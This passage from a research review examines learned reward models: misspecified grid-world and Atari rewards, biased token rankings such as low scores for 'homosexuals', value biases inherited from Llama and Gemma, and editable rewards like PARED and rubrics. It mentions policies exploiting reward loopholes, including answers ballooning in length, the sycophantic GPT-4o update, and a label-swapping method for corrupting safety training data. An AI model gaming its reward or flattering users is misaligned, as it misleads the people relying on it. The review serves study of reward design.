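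The first test was a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. A network learned to predict the true reward directly from pictures of the grid before and after each step of an expert's play. This is much easier than learning from people's choices, and the network's predictions closely matched the true rewards on the expert's play.

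The team then calculated how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Only the "after" picture mattered much. This was odd, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the "after" picture alone doesn't show where the goal was. The team guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which was to give 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. They checked the guess with pictures they made by hand:

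- With no goal anywhere, the score was close to 1. It should have been 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, the score was close to 0. It should have been 1.
- With many goals and the agent on one of them, the score was negative. It should have been 1.

Michaud and colleagues next trained new policies in a grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. The policies still did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. The wrong rule was therefore visible in the reward's scores but not in the policies' behaviour. They also described a grid in which the reward would fail badly, where an object removes all the goals when the agent touches it, but they didn't build it.

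They found something similar in Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display at the edge of the screen. When they hid the display, the reward became much noisier. Yet a policy trained on this noisy reward earned 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned without the display. With the display visible, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, 41% of what the true reward's policy earned.

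Inspection correctly predicted how the scores would change, but not whether a new policy would perform worse. The maps treat every change in score as important, even one that leaves the best policy unchanged. A retraining test can instead miss a wrong score that doesn't affect the new policy. In the two-goal grid, for example, it would have passed a reward that gave 1 for an empty grid.

### Scoring every one-word answer

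A language reward model gives a number to any text, so a researcher can score all possible texts up to some short length. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten open reward models, nine of which were in the top twenty on RewardBench. The models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and were based on Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2. The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

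Two of the models came from one developer, who had trained them for the same purpose.

| | Gemma-based model, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, wonder, hope | freedom, life, imagination, opportunity |
| Among the lowest scores | words for violence, slurs, "Hitler", "blacks" | fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

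In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" ranked second from last in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear mostly in the harmful answers that labellers reject, so the network learns to give low scores to the names themselves. They didn't test this by examining or changing the training data.

A search for low-scoring phrases of two or three tokens gives some support to this explanation. In the small Gemma-based model, phrases containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst thing. A low score is right for the question about the worst thing, but low scores on both suggest that the model penalises the word wherever it appears, rather than ranking the group low. That would still be harmful, because a policy trained on such a reward could learn to avoid mentioning these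 groups at all.

### Disagreement between models and with people

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which to rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the public ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. If ties are rare, a model and the public would put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time, and two models about 78%, compared with 50% by chance.

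| Item | Public rank | Typical rank in the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The disagreement with the public is hard to interpret, because the site's visitors are volunteers, they see pictures, and "Which do you rank higher?" isn't quite the question the models were given. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence, because all ten were given the same question. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The models had similar benchmark positions, so a developer who used those to pick one would have been choosing between noticeably different rankings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which tested five open reward models for social bias, including two of these ten, makes a related point in its title.

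The wording of the question also affected the scores. Many words scored badly as answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". If a reward model simply ranked things by value, the best answers to the first question would be the worst answers to the second. The models also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones on the positive question, while five of the ten did the reverse on the negative question.

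Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who focus more on good features when choosing an option and on bad ones when rejecting it. A less worrying explanation is that a reward model scores replies, and "murder" and "boredom" are equally useless replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. If so, the score for "love" measures how good an answer it is, and only indirectly how much the model values love.

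Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. A significant effect then remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Labellers presumably weren't choosing answers for their common words. The researchers suspected that the preference came from the language models on which the reward models were built, which had learned to predict likely words.

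### Values inherited from Llama and Gemma

The 2025 rankings were weak evidence that the base model mattered. Models with the same base gave more similar rankings, but most of that similarity disappeared once the analysis accounted for their positions on RewardBench. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the base model's influence directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

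The researchers used a psychologists' dictionary of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models. In versions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. In versions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the differences reflect values.

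The difference was moderate, and in both groups the ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

A second dictionary of moral terms gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both the positive and the negative questions, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. A difference in values should reverse when the question is reversed, so these results may only reflect how readily each model accepts certain words.

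Christian and colleagues then found the same split in the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the earlier, pretrained versions.

They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the mathematics behind DPO. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word, log(q/p) acts as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. On its own, this ratio can be huge for junk words that neither model would ever write, so the team multiplied it by the average probability:

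score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is the average probability, 0.35, times the log ratio, 1.79, or about 0.63. A junk word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically 0. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

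### How much preference data it takes

Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, trained both with the same settings and preference pairs, and repeated the comparison with different sources and amounts of data. The table also includes a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and a pair of published models.

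| Reward models | Preference pairs | Agency and communion gap between bases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork data | about 77,000 | Narrowed early in training, then persisted |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback data | 13,000 to 106,000 | Smaller with more data; mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs |
| Qwen compared with Llama and Gemma, both datasets | 13,000 to 106,000 | Did not close |
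| Llama and Gemma, published by another developer | more than 630,000, plus Skywork data | Still large |

In the Skywork runs, the team scored the whole vocabulary every 1,000 steps during training, which lasted about 9,600 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the first check, then narrowed as the preference data pulled them towards each other, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The Gemma-based model came to give higher scores to "choice", and the Llama-based model to "families" and "marriages".

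In the 630,000-pair result, the developer used a method that deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. The result therefore does not show that ordinary training would leave so much of the base model's preferences in place. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because those models had the same training as the team's others. Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others, if anything, widened on the Skywork data.

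The gap may persist because comparisons between chatbot answers probably contain little information about whether freedom is greater than love, so the network relies on what it had already learned. The training method may also have contributed. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights, and they didn't check whether training the whole network would remove more of the gap.

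The researchers also didn't train any policies on these rewards. The paper says the bias shows up in language models' behaviour, but its evidence is that agency or communion words get the highest scores. Whether a policy trained on a Llama-based reward would talk more about freedom in ordinary conversation is untested.

The finding still matters for reuse, because a reward model can carry preferences from its own base model into another developer's policy, including ones that nobody labelling the data would have chosen. This is a separate risk from the one Malik and colleagues had found, that a reward model can train a policy badly when the two come from different lineages. Amazon's Rufus-Air, for example, descends from GLM but was trained with a Qwen3-based reward model. The 2026 experiments covered only Qwen2.5, so they don't show which preferences, if any, Rufus-Air picked up from its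 reward model.

### Reading features inside the network

Scoring words shows what a reward model favours but not how it arrives at the score. One way to examine the process is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the reward model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as a refusal or a calculation.

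In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for features connected with safety. They trained small Llama-based reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, extracted 16,384 features, and picked out those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated how relevant each was to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, people's ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly more than 80% of the time. The team kept 32 features with the top rating.

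They tested the features by using them to corrupt the training data. They chose the 5% of pairs in which the features indicated the biggest safety advantage for the preferred answer, swapped the labels, and trained a new reward model. If the features were meaningless, this should have done no more harm than swapping labels at random. The table gives RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

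| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features identified pairs that taught the model about safety and little else. This is better evidence than a plausible label, though it also gives attackers a method. Using the features to clean the data helped less. The best of the five amounts tried was removing the 4% of pairs with the worst safety scores, which raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in this model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in a larger one.

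In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) calculated the reward directly from such features, as a weighted sum. They selected the feature most associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely moved. Changing one weight in a sum necessarily affects only the answers in which that feature is active, so the experiment's finding is that the feature was rarely active elsewhere. They didn't train a policy on the altered reward.

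Accuracy didn't drop. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when the same-sized feature layer started from random weights. But the feature labels, which GPT-4o wrote, are less reliable than the reward arithmetic. One feature labelled as ethical considerations was active on a stock offer to answer further questions. Another, labelled as derogatory and offensive, was active on a mild joke about sausages. Someone who raised the weight of the "ethical considerations" feature to make the reward more ethical might also be rewarding polite endings.

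A common shortcut for estimating a component's importance in an ordinary reward model is to measure how much it appears to add to the final score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these estimates with how much each component actually affects the score, using about 695 answer pairs for each of two of the ten models from the one-word study. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork's model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so the shortcut was no guide to which components mattered.

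### Whether a separate reward makes values inspectable

Christian and colleagues could compare how ten reward models rank one-word answers only because several small developers had kept and published the models. They describe a reward model as usually a "disposable reagent", used up in making a chat model. None of the ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. For the most widely used assistants, only the company's own staff can inspect the values in a separate reward model, and only if they have kept it.

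The comparison of "Freedom" and "Love" across Llama and Gemma used only published language models, so a separate reward model isn't necessary, but it does make the work easier. When the 2025 team checked which words tuned chat models were most likely to write in answer to the same question, they mostly got "The" and "A", although a different prompt might have worked better.

Researchers can score any input with a reward model, but they are still far from understanding the reward well enough to predict what it will favour in a new case. Michaud and colleagues managed this for the scores in a tiny grid. Knowing that a language reward model puts "homosexuals" near the bottom of a word list isn't enough to predict how it would score a paragraph about marriage law. Michaud and colleagues also warned that their methods could give a false sense of security, because failing to find a fault doesn't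 prove there is none.

### Whether it is a compact statement of human values

A reward model outputs a single number for each answer, but the rule that produces the number is not compact. The IRL reward for helicopter flight had 24 features, while the smallest of the ten reward models has 2 billion parameters. The largest readable version by Zhang, Shi and colleagues has 65,536 feature weights, of which up to 192 count towards any one score. It still needs half of an 8-billion-parameter language model to calculate the features.

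A large network can follow a short rule, so a reward model's size alone doesn't determine whether its values can be described briefly. The grid-world reward followed a rule that fits in a sentence, though it was the wrong rule. Nobody has found a comparably short description of a language reward model's preferences.

The more serious objection to calling these rewards statements of human values is that reward models inherit leanings from the language models they are built on. In the 2026 experiments, everything the reward models learned from the preference data was in a small set of added weights, which are meaningless without the underlying language model. Two reward models trained on the same 77,000 comparisons still ranked agency and communion differently, so the difference can't have come from the labellers.

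## Designs for rewards that are kept, read and edited

Some researchers have set out to design rewards that other people can read or repair. Their work ranges from a plan untested on language models to a small, readable reward that has trained policies from two model families. None of the ten reward models in the one-word studies was built for this purpose.

### A plan to learn rewards without a policy

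Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning a reward and a policy together has a built-in cost, which they call "Alignment Waste", because the reward can't move to a new kind of model and nobody can correct it without retraining. They propose learning the reward separately, from expert data alone, so that a team can inspect and repair it before any policy trains on it. Theirs is a position paper from a conference track for speculative ideas, and it only sketches how the method would apply to language models. A network such as a sparse autoencoder would extract features from text, and the reward would score them. That reward could either train a model or filter its answers.

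Their complaint fits DPO well, because DPO leaves the reward spread through the policy's weights. It fits ordinary RLHF less well, because the reward model is a separate network. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes with one reward model, and Amazon used a reward model from another developer. Reward models can work badly across model lineages, but this is not inevitable, as the term implies it is.

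In the simplest version of the plan, a network learns to give high scores to situations in the expert's records and low scores to known bad ones, if examples are available. Malomgré and Simoens accept that without bad examples, the reward only implies that anything unlike the expert's behaviour is bad. Sun and van der Schaar's review describes the underlying difficulty that a learner that can't interact with the environment can't explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

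A score for resembling the expert can also fail to reflect the expert's goal. In the maze that Fu and colleagues altered, for example, a reward for being where the expert had been would have encouraged the agent to follow the old path to the blocked side.

### The part tested in simulators

The two researchers had already tested one component of the plan. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on states from expert demonstrations. Such a network reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reconstruction error suggests that a state is expert-like. A separate formula turns the error into a reward. The reward is 1 below a minimum error and 0 above a maximum, and in between it is

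e^(−kx)

where x is how far the error lies between the two limits and k sets how steeply the reward falls. Halfway between them, the reward is 0.61 if k is 1 and 0.08 if k is 5. A person can therefore make the reward stricter without retraining the network, although the change applies everywhere and can't fix a fault in one place.

The reward stayed fixed while agents trained on five simulated movement tasks. The demonstrations included only every fifth state and no actions. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents reached the expert's level on the learned reward alone. In three other tasks, agents did better with the learned reward added to the true reward than with the true reward alone. In HalfCheetah, adding it didn't help. The robots kept the same bodies throughout, so these results don't show whether the reward would transfer to a changed body, which Fu and colleagues tested with the damaged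 ant.

Adding this reward can change the best policy, because a bonus for every step spent in an expert-like state can make it worthwhile to linger there. Malomgré and Simoens claimed that it doesn't, because the reward depends only on the state, but the 1999 shaping theorem doesn't support that. The theorem covers rewards that are a difference between the potentials of two states. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the bonus shrinks to zero, as they suggest it could.

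The 2026 plan uses a proper difference of potentials. This term can only help the agent find the best policy sooner; it can't make that policy safer, because it can't change which policy is best. For unsafe policies, the plan instead uses the learned reward as a hard penalty, so mistakes in the reward can change what the policy does.

### Auditing and patching

Malomgré and Simoens expect a learned reward to contain mistakes, so their plan includes a repeating cycle of repair, the "Alignment Flywheel":

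1. *Set constraints.* The team filters the expert data, trains the reward and writes down rules that it should respect.
2. *Search for faults.* Some programs look for inputs that the reward scores wrongly, while others track which areas nobody has searched.
3. *Group the faults.* An expert judges a few examples from each group, and the system applies the verdict to similar cases.
4. *Patch and retest.* The team corrects the reward, attacks the correction and checks it against known good cases before an expert approves it.

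Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, built a prototype that patches flaws in a learned reward, and tested it on a reward learned from a path through a cube. They divided the cube into 8,000 cells. The reward was above a small threshold in 783 cells near the path, as it should be, but also in 4,927 cells further away, which they counted as flaws. Each patch subtracted a bell-shaped amount from the reward around a flaw, and a planning program shrank or rejected patches that would lower the reward too much in the good cells. After 12 rounds, no flaws remained, and the reward was still above the threshold in all 783 good cells.

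Local patches can remove known errors without retraining the network, and a team can undo each update because it has a version number. But the program already contained the rule for what counted as a flaw, which was being more than 0.34 from the path. One line of code could have used that rule to set the reward to zero beyond that distance, whereas the repair took 739 patches. No such rule exists for identifying a bad answer to a question about grief or tax. The experiment also included no policy, so it did not test whether one could exploit the patched reward.

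Malomgré and Simoens's second demonstration used 15 messages to an imaginary patient portal, with a hand-made scoring program in place of a learned reward. At first the system allowed six draft replies and referred nine to a person. After two updates it allowed nine and blocked six. The updates and the final check used the same cases, and Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that the result is evidence about clinical safety.

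To support the larger plan, a patched reward would have to hold up when a new policy is trained from scratch to maximise it. A patch made in response to one policy's behaviour would also have to work on the next policy, preferably one from a different lineage.

### PARED's eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to the older form of IRL, in which a reward is a set of weights on named features. Their method, PARED, describes every answer with eight numbers:

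- helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 1 to 10 by a language model, Gemma 3 27B;
- the shares of the answer's vocabulary that belong to five topics, which an algorithm finds automatically;
- length in tokens.

A discriminator, here a logistic regression, then learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's answers. It uses the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair, so it has 44 weights and a constant. An answer's reward is the natural logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer with a probability of 90% gets a reward of −0.11, and one with 50% gets −0.69.

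Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from language models. For the main experiments, GPT-5.1 answered prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset twice, once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, so the same feature could count differently for each.

The reward was only modestly useful for choosing between answers. When it picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its pick better than a random alternative 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which could be chance. Yet the discriminators scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above GPT-OSS-20B's answers 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When GPT-5.1 wrote both answers, one with the audience instructions and one without, the pooled figure fell from about 88% to 68%, so the discriminators had evidently learned in part to recognize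 which model wrote the text. Wiliński and colleagues also noticed that the 16 candidates were often similar, which left the reward little to choose between.

Training gave larger gains. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the trained policy to the original, again leaving out ties. The first row is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, and the others add a second stage to it.

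| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Then the average of helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED did better than maximising two of its own inputs, so the demonstrations helped it weigh the features. On Gemma, the simple average did much better than PARED, and PARED's gain over fine-tuning came almost entirely from the children's answers. DPO was at a disadvantage on Gemma because the rejected answers in its training pairs came from Qwen.

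The Gemma experiment transferred PARED's method but not its learned reward, because PARED fitted new discriminators to Gemma's answers. The weights alone would have been hard to carry over. PARED finds a new set of five topics in each run, so a weight on "topic 3" is meaningless in another run without the original topic model. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores also need a network with 27 billion parameters. A person can read how PARED combines its features, but not how Gemma scores an answer's helpfulness.

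*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four named signals to a text network: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. On Anthropic's comparisons, this raised a standard measure of how well the scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The reward can respond to qualities that the four signals miss, whereas PARED is limited to its eight. But the network supplies much of the score and changes the effect of each signal, so the weights on the four signals don't fully explain the reward.

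### A frozen reward and an edited one

PARED normally refits its discriminators throughout training. To test whether this mattered, Wiliński and colleagues froze them after the first fit and trained the fine-tuned Qwen policy again. The policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 553 to 648 with refitting. By the last check, the frozen reward, which is meant to score how expert-like an answer is, scored an expert demonstration above a policy answer only about 8% of the time.

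The weights showed why. Length and its square had positive weights for both audiences, so the frozen reward tended to keep rising as answers grew longer, even though the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. These weights had to be read together with the negative weight on the product of length and helpfulness, which made extra length count for less in answers that Gemma had rated as more helpful.

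The researchers also ran both versions without the length feature. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model.

| Features in the reward | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The top row is good evidence for renewing a reward as the policy changes, but the bottom row supports the older aim, because the frozen reward did about as well as the refitted one after someone removed the faulty feature. Few people could make such an edit to an ordinary reward model, where fixes for length bias have sometimes moved the problem elsewhere. The seven-feature reward could also have other loopholes that 1,250 steps of training didn't expose, and the same kind of language-model judge decided what counted as an improvement.

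The missing experiment is to train Gemma on the frozen seven-feature reward fitted to Qwen's answers, along with its topic model, and have people compare the results. This would take fairly few resources. If Gemma improved, PARED would have produced a portable reward as well as a portable method.

### Rubrics and constitutions

Developers can also write the standard down and have a language model apply it. In rubric-based training, every prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a judge model decides which of them an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula for the score:

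reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / (total of all weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining the likely causes, and 2 for not guessing a drug dose. An answer that advises urgent care but omits the causes and guesses a dose scores 5/10, or 0.5. If a doctor thinks this score is too high and raises the last weight from 2 to 10, the same answer scores 5/18, or 0.28. Because the doctor can inspect the rubric, they can predict the effect of the change before anyone trains a policy.

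Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubric training with training on a judge's single overall rating. Their best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics also made the results depend less on the size of the judge, presumably because a small model can check one criterion more easily than it can weigh up a whole answer.

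Changing the judge changes the reward, even if the rubrics stay the same. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two different judges to train policies on the same set of science rubrics. A policy trained with a judge built on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a rubric score of 0.643, up from 0.232. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts, the score was 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. If a team uses a company's private model as its judge, it may be unable to return to an old version, because the company may have stopped offering it.

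Rubrics seem reusable across policies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used expert-written criteria to train models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the training generalised to agent benchmarks it hadn't used. But a rubric is usually written for one prompt. Criteria for judging an answer about chest pain don't help with judging one about tenancy law, so a collection of rubrics is more like an annotated set of examples than a short statement of values.

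A constitution is closer to such a statement, because one document of general principles applies to every prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its choices train a reward model. The document can outlast that reward model and any policy trained on it, and people outside the company can read it and object to it. But a principle such as "avoid causing harm" leaves far more to the judge than a rubric item such as "advises urgent care", so the results measured for rubrics may not hold for constitutions.

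Either kind of document could serve as the lasting reward only if several judges applied it similarly enough to produce policies that people rate alike. Editing a sentence would also have to change the policy's behaviour in the way a reader would expect.

### Keeping the recipe and renewing the reward

If every policy eventually finds loopholes, a developer has little reason to preserve any one reward. Fresh labels closed the loopholes in Atari during training, and refitting did the same for PARED. On this view, it is worth keeping the comparisons or demonstrations, the instructions to the people or models that produced them, and the training procedure. Malik and colleagues similarly advise taking a reward model's recipe and rebuilding the model. A team can also rebuild the reward on a better language model when one appears and relabel old examples if its standards change.

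PARED fits this view rather well. Its values came from two written instructions to GPT-5.1, one asking for helpful answers with ordinary safety precautions and the other for stricter answers suitable for children. The demonstrations followed those instructions and stayed fixed throughout training. The 44 weights only recorded how the policy differed from the demonstrations at that point in training. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this signal fades as the policy gets closer to the demonstrations, so a discriminator from late in a successful run may be of little use for training the next policy.

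However, constantly renewing the reward makes mistakes harder to trace. Suppose an assistant becomes more flattering after an update that changed the comparisons, the reward model and the policy's training. If the team has deleted the old reward, it can't check whether the new one favours flattery more than the old one. Malomgré and Simoens argue that keeping rewards under version control would let a team tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the policy's training. OpenAI had a similar problem when its GPT-4o update proved sycophantic and it had to work out which of several changes was to blame.

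An old reward isn't enough as a reference, though. PARED's frozen reward scored answers of 1,480 tokens above the demonstrations, so a team that trusted it would have concluded that the policy's answers were better than the demonstrations. The held-out demonstrations exposed the error. A developer can train on a renewed reward and keep the earlier versions and a fixed set of human-judged examples to find out what changed.

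The recipe also has to determine the values it is meant to preserve. Two teams that follow it with different base models should get rewards that agree on examples people have judged, including examples unlike the training data. The Llama and Gemma reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on the same comparisons scored words for freedom and love differently, so a recipe that leaves out the base model is incomplete.
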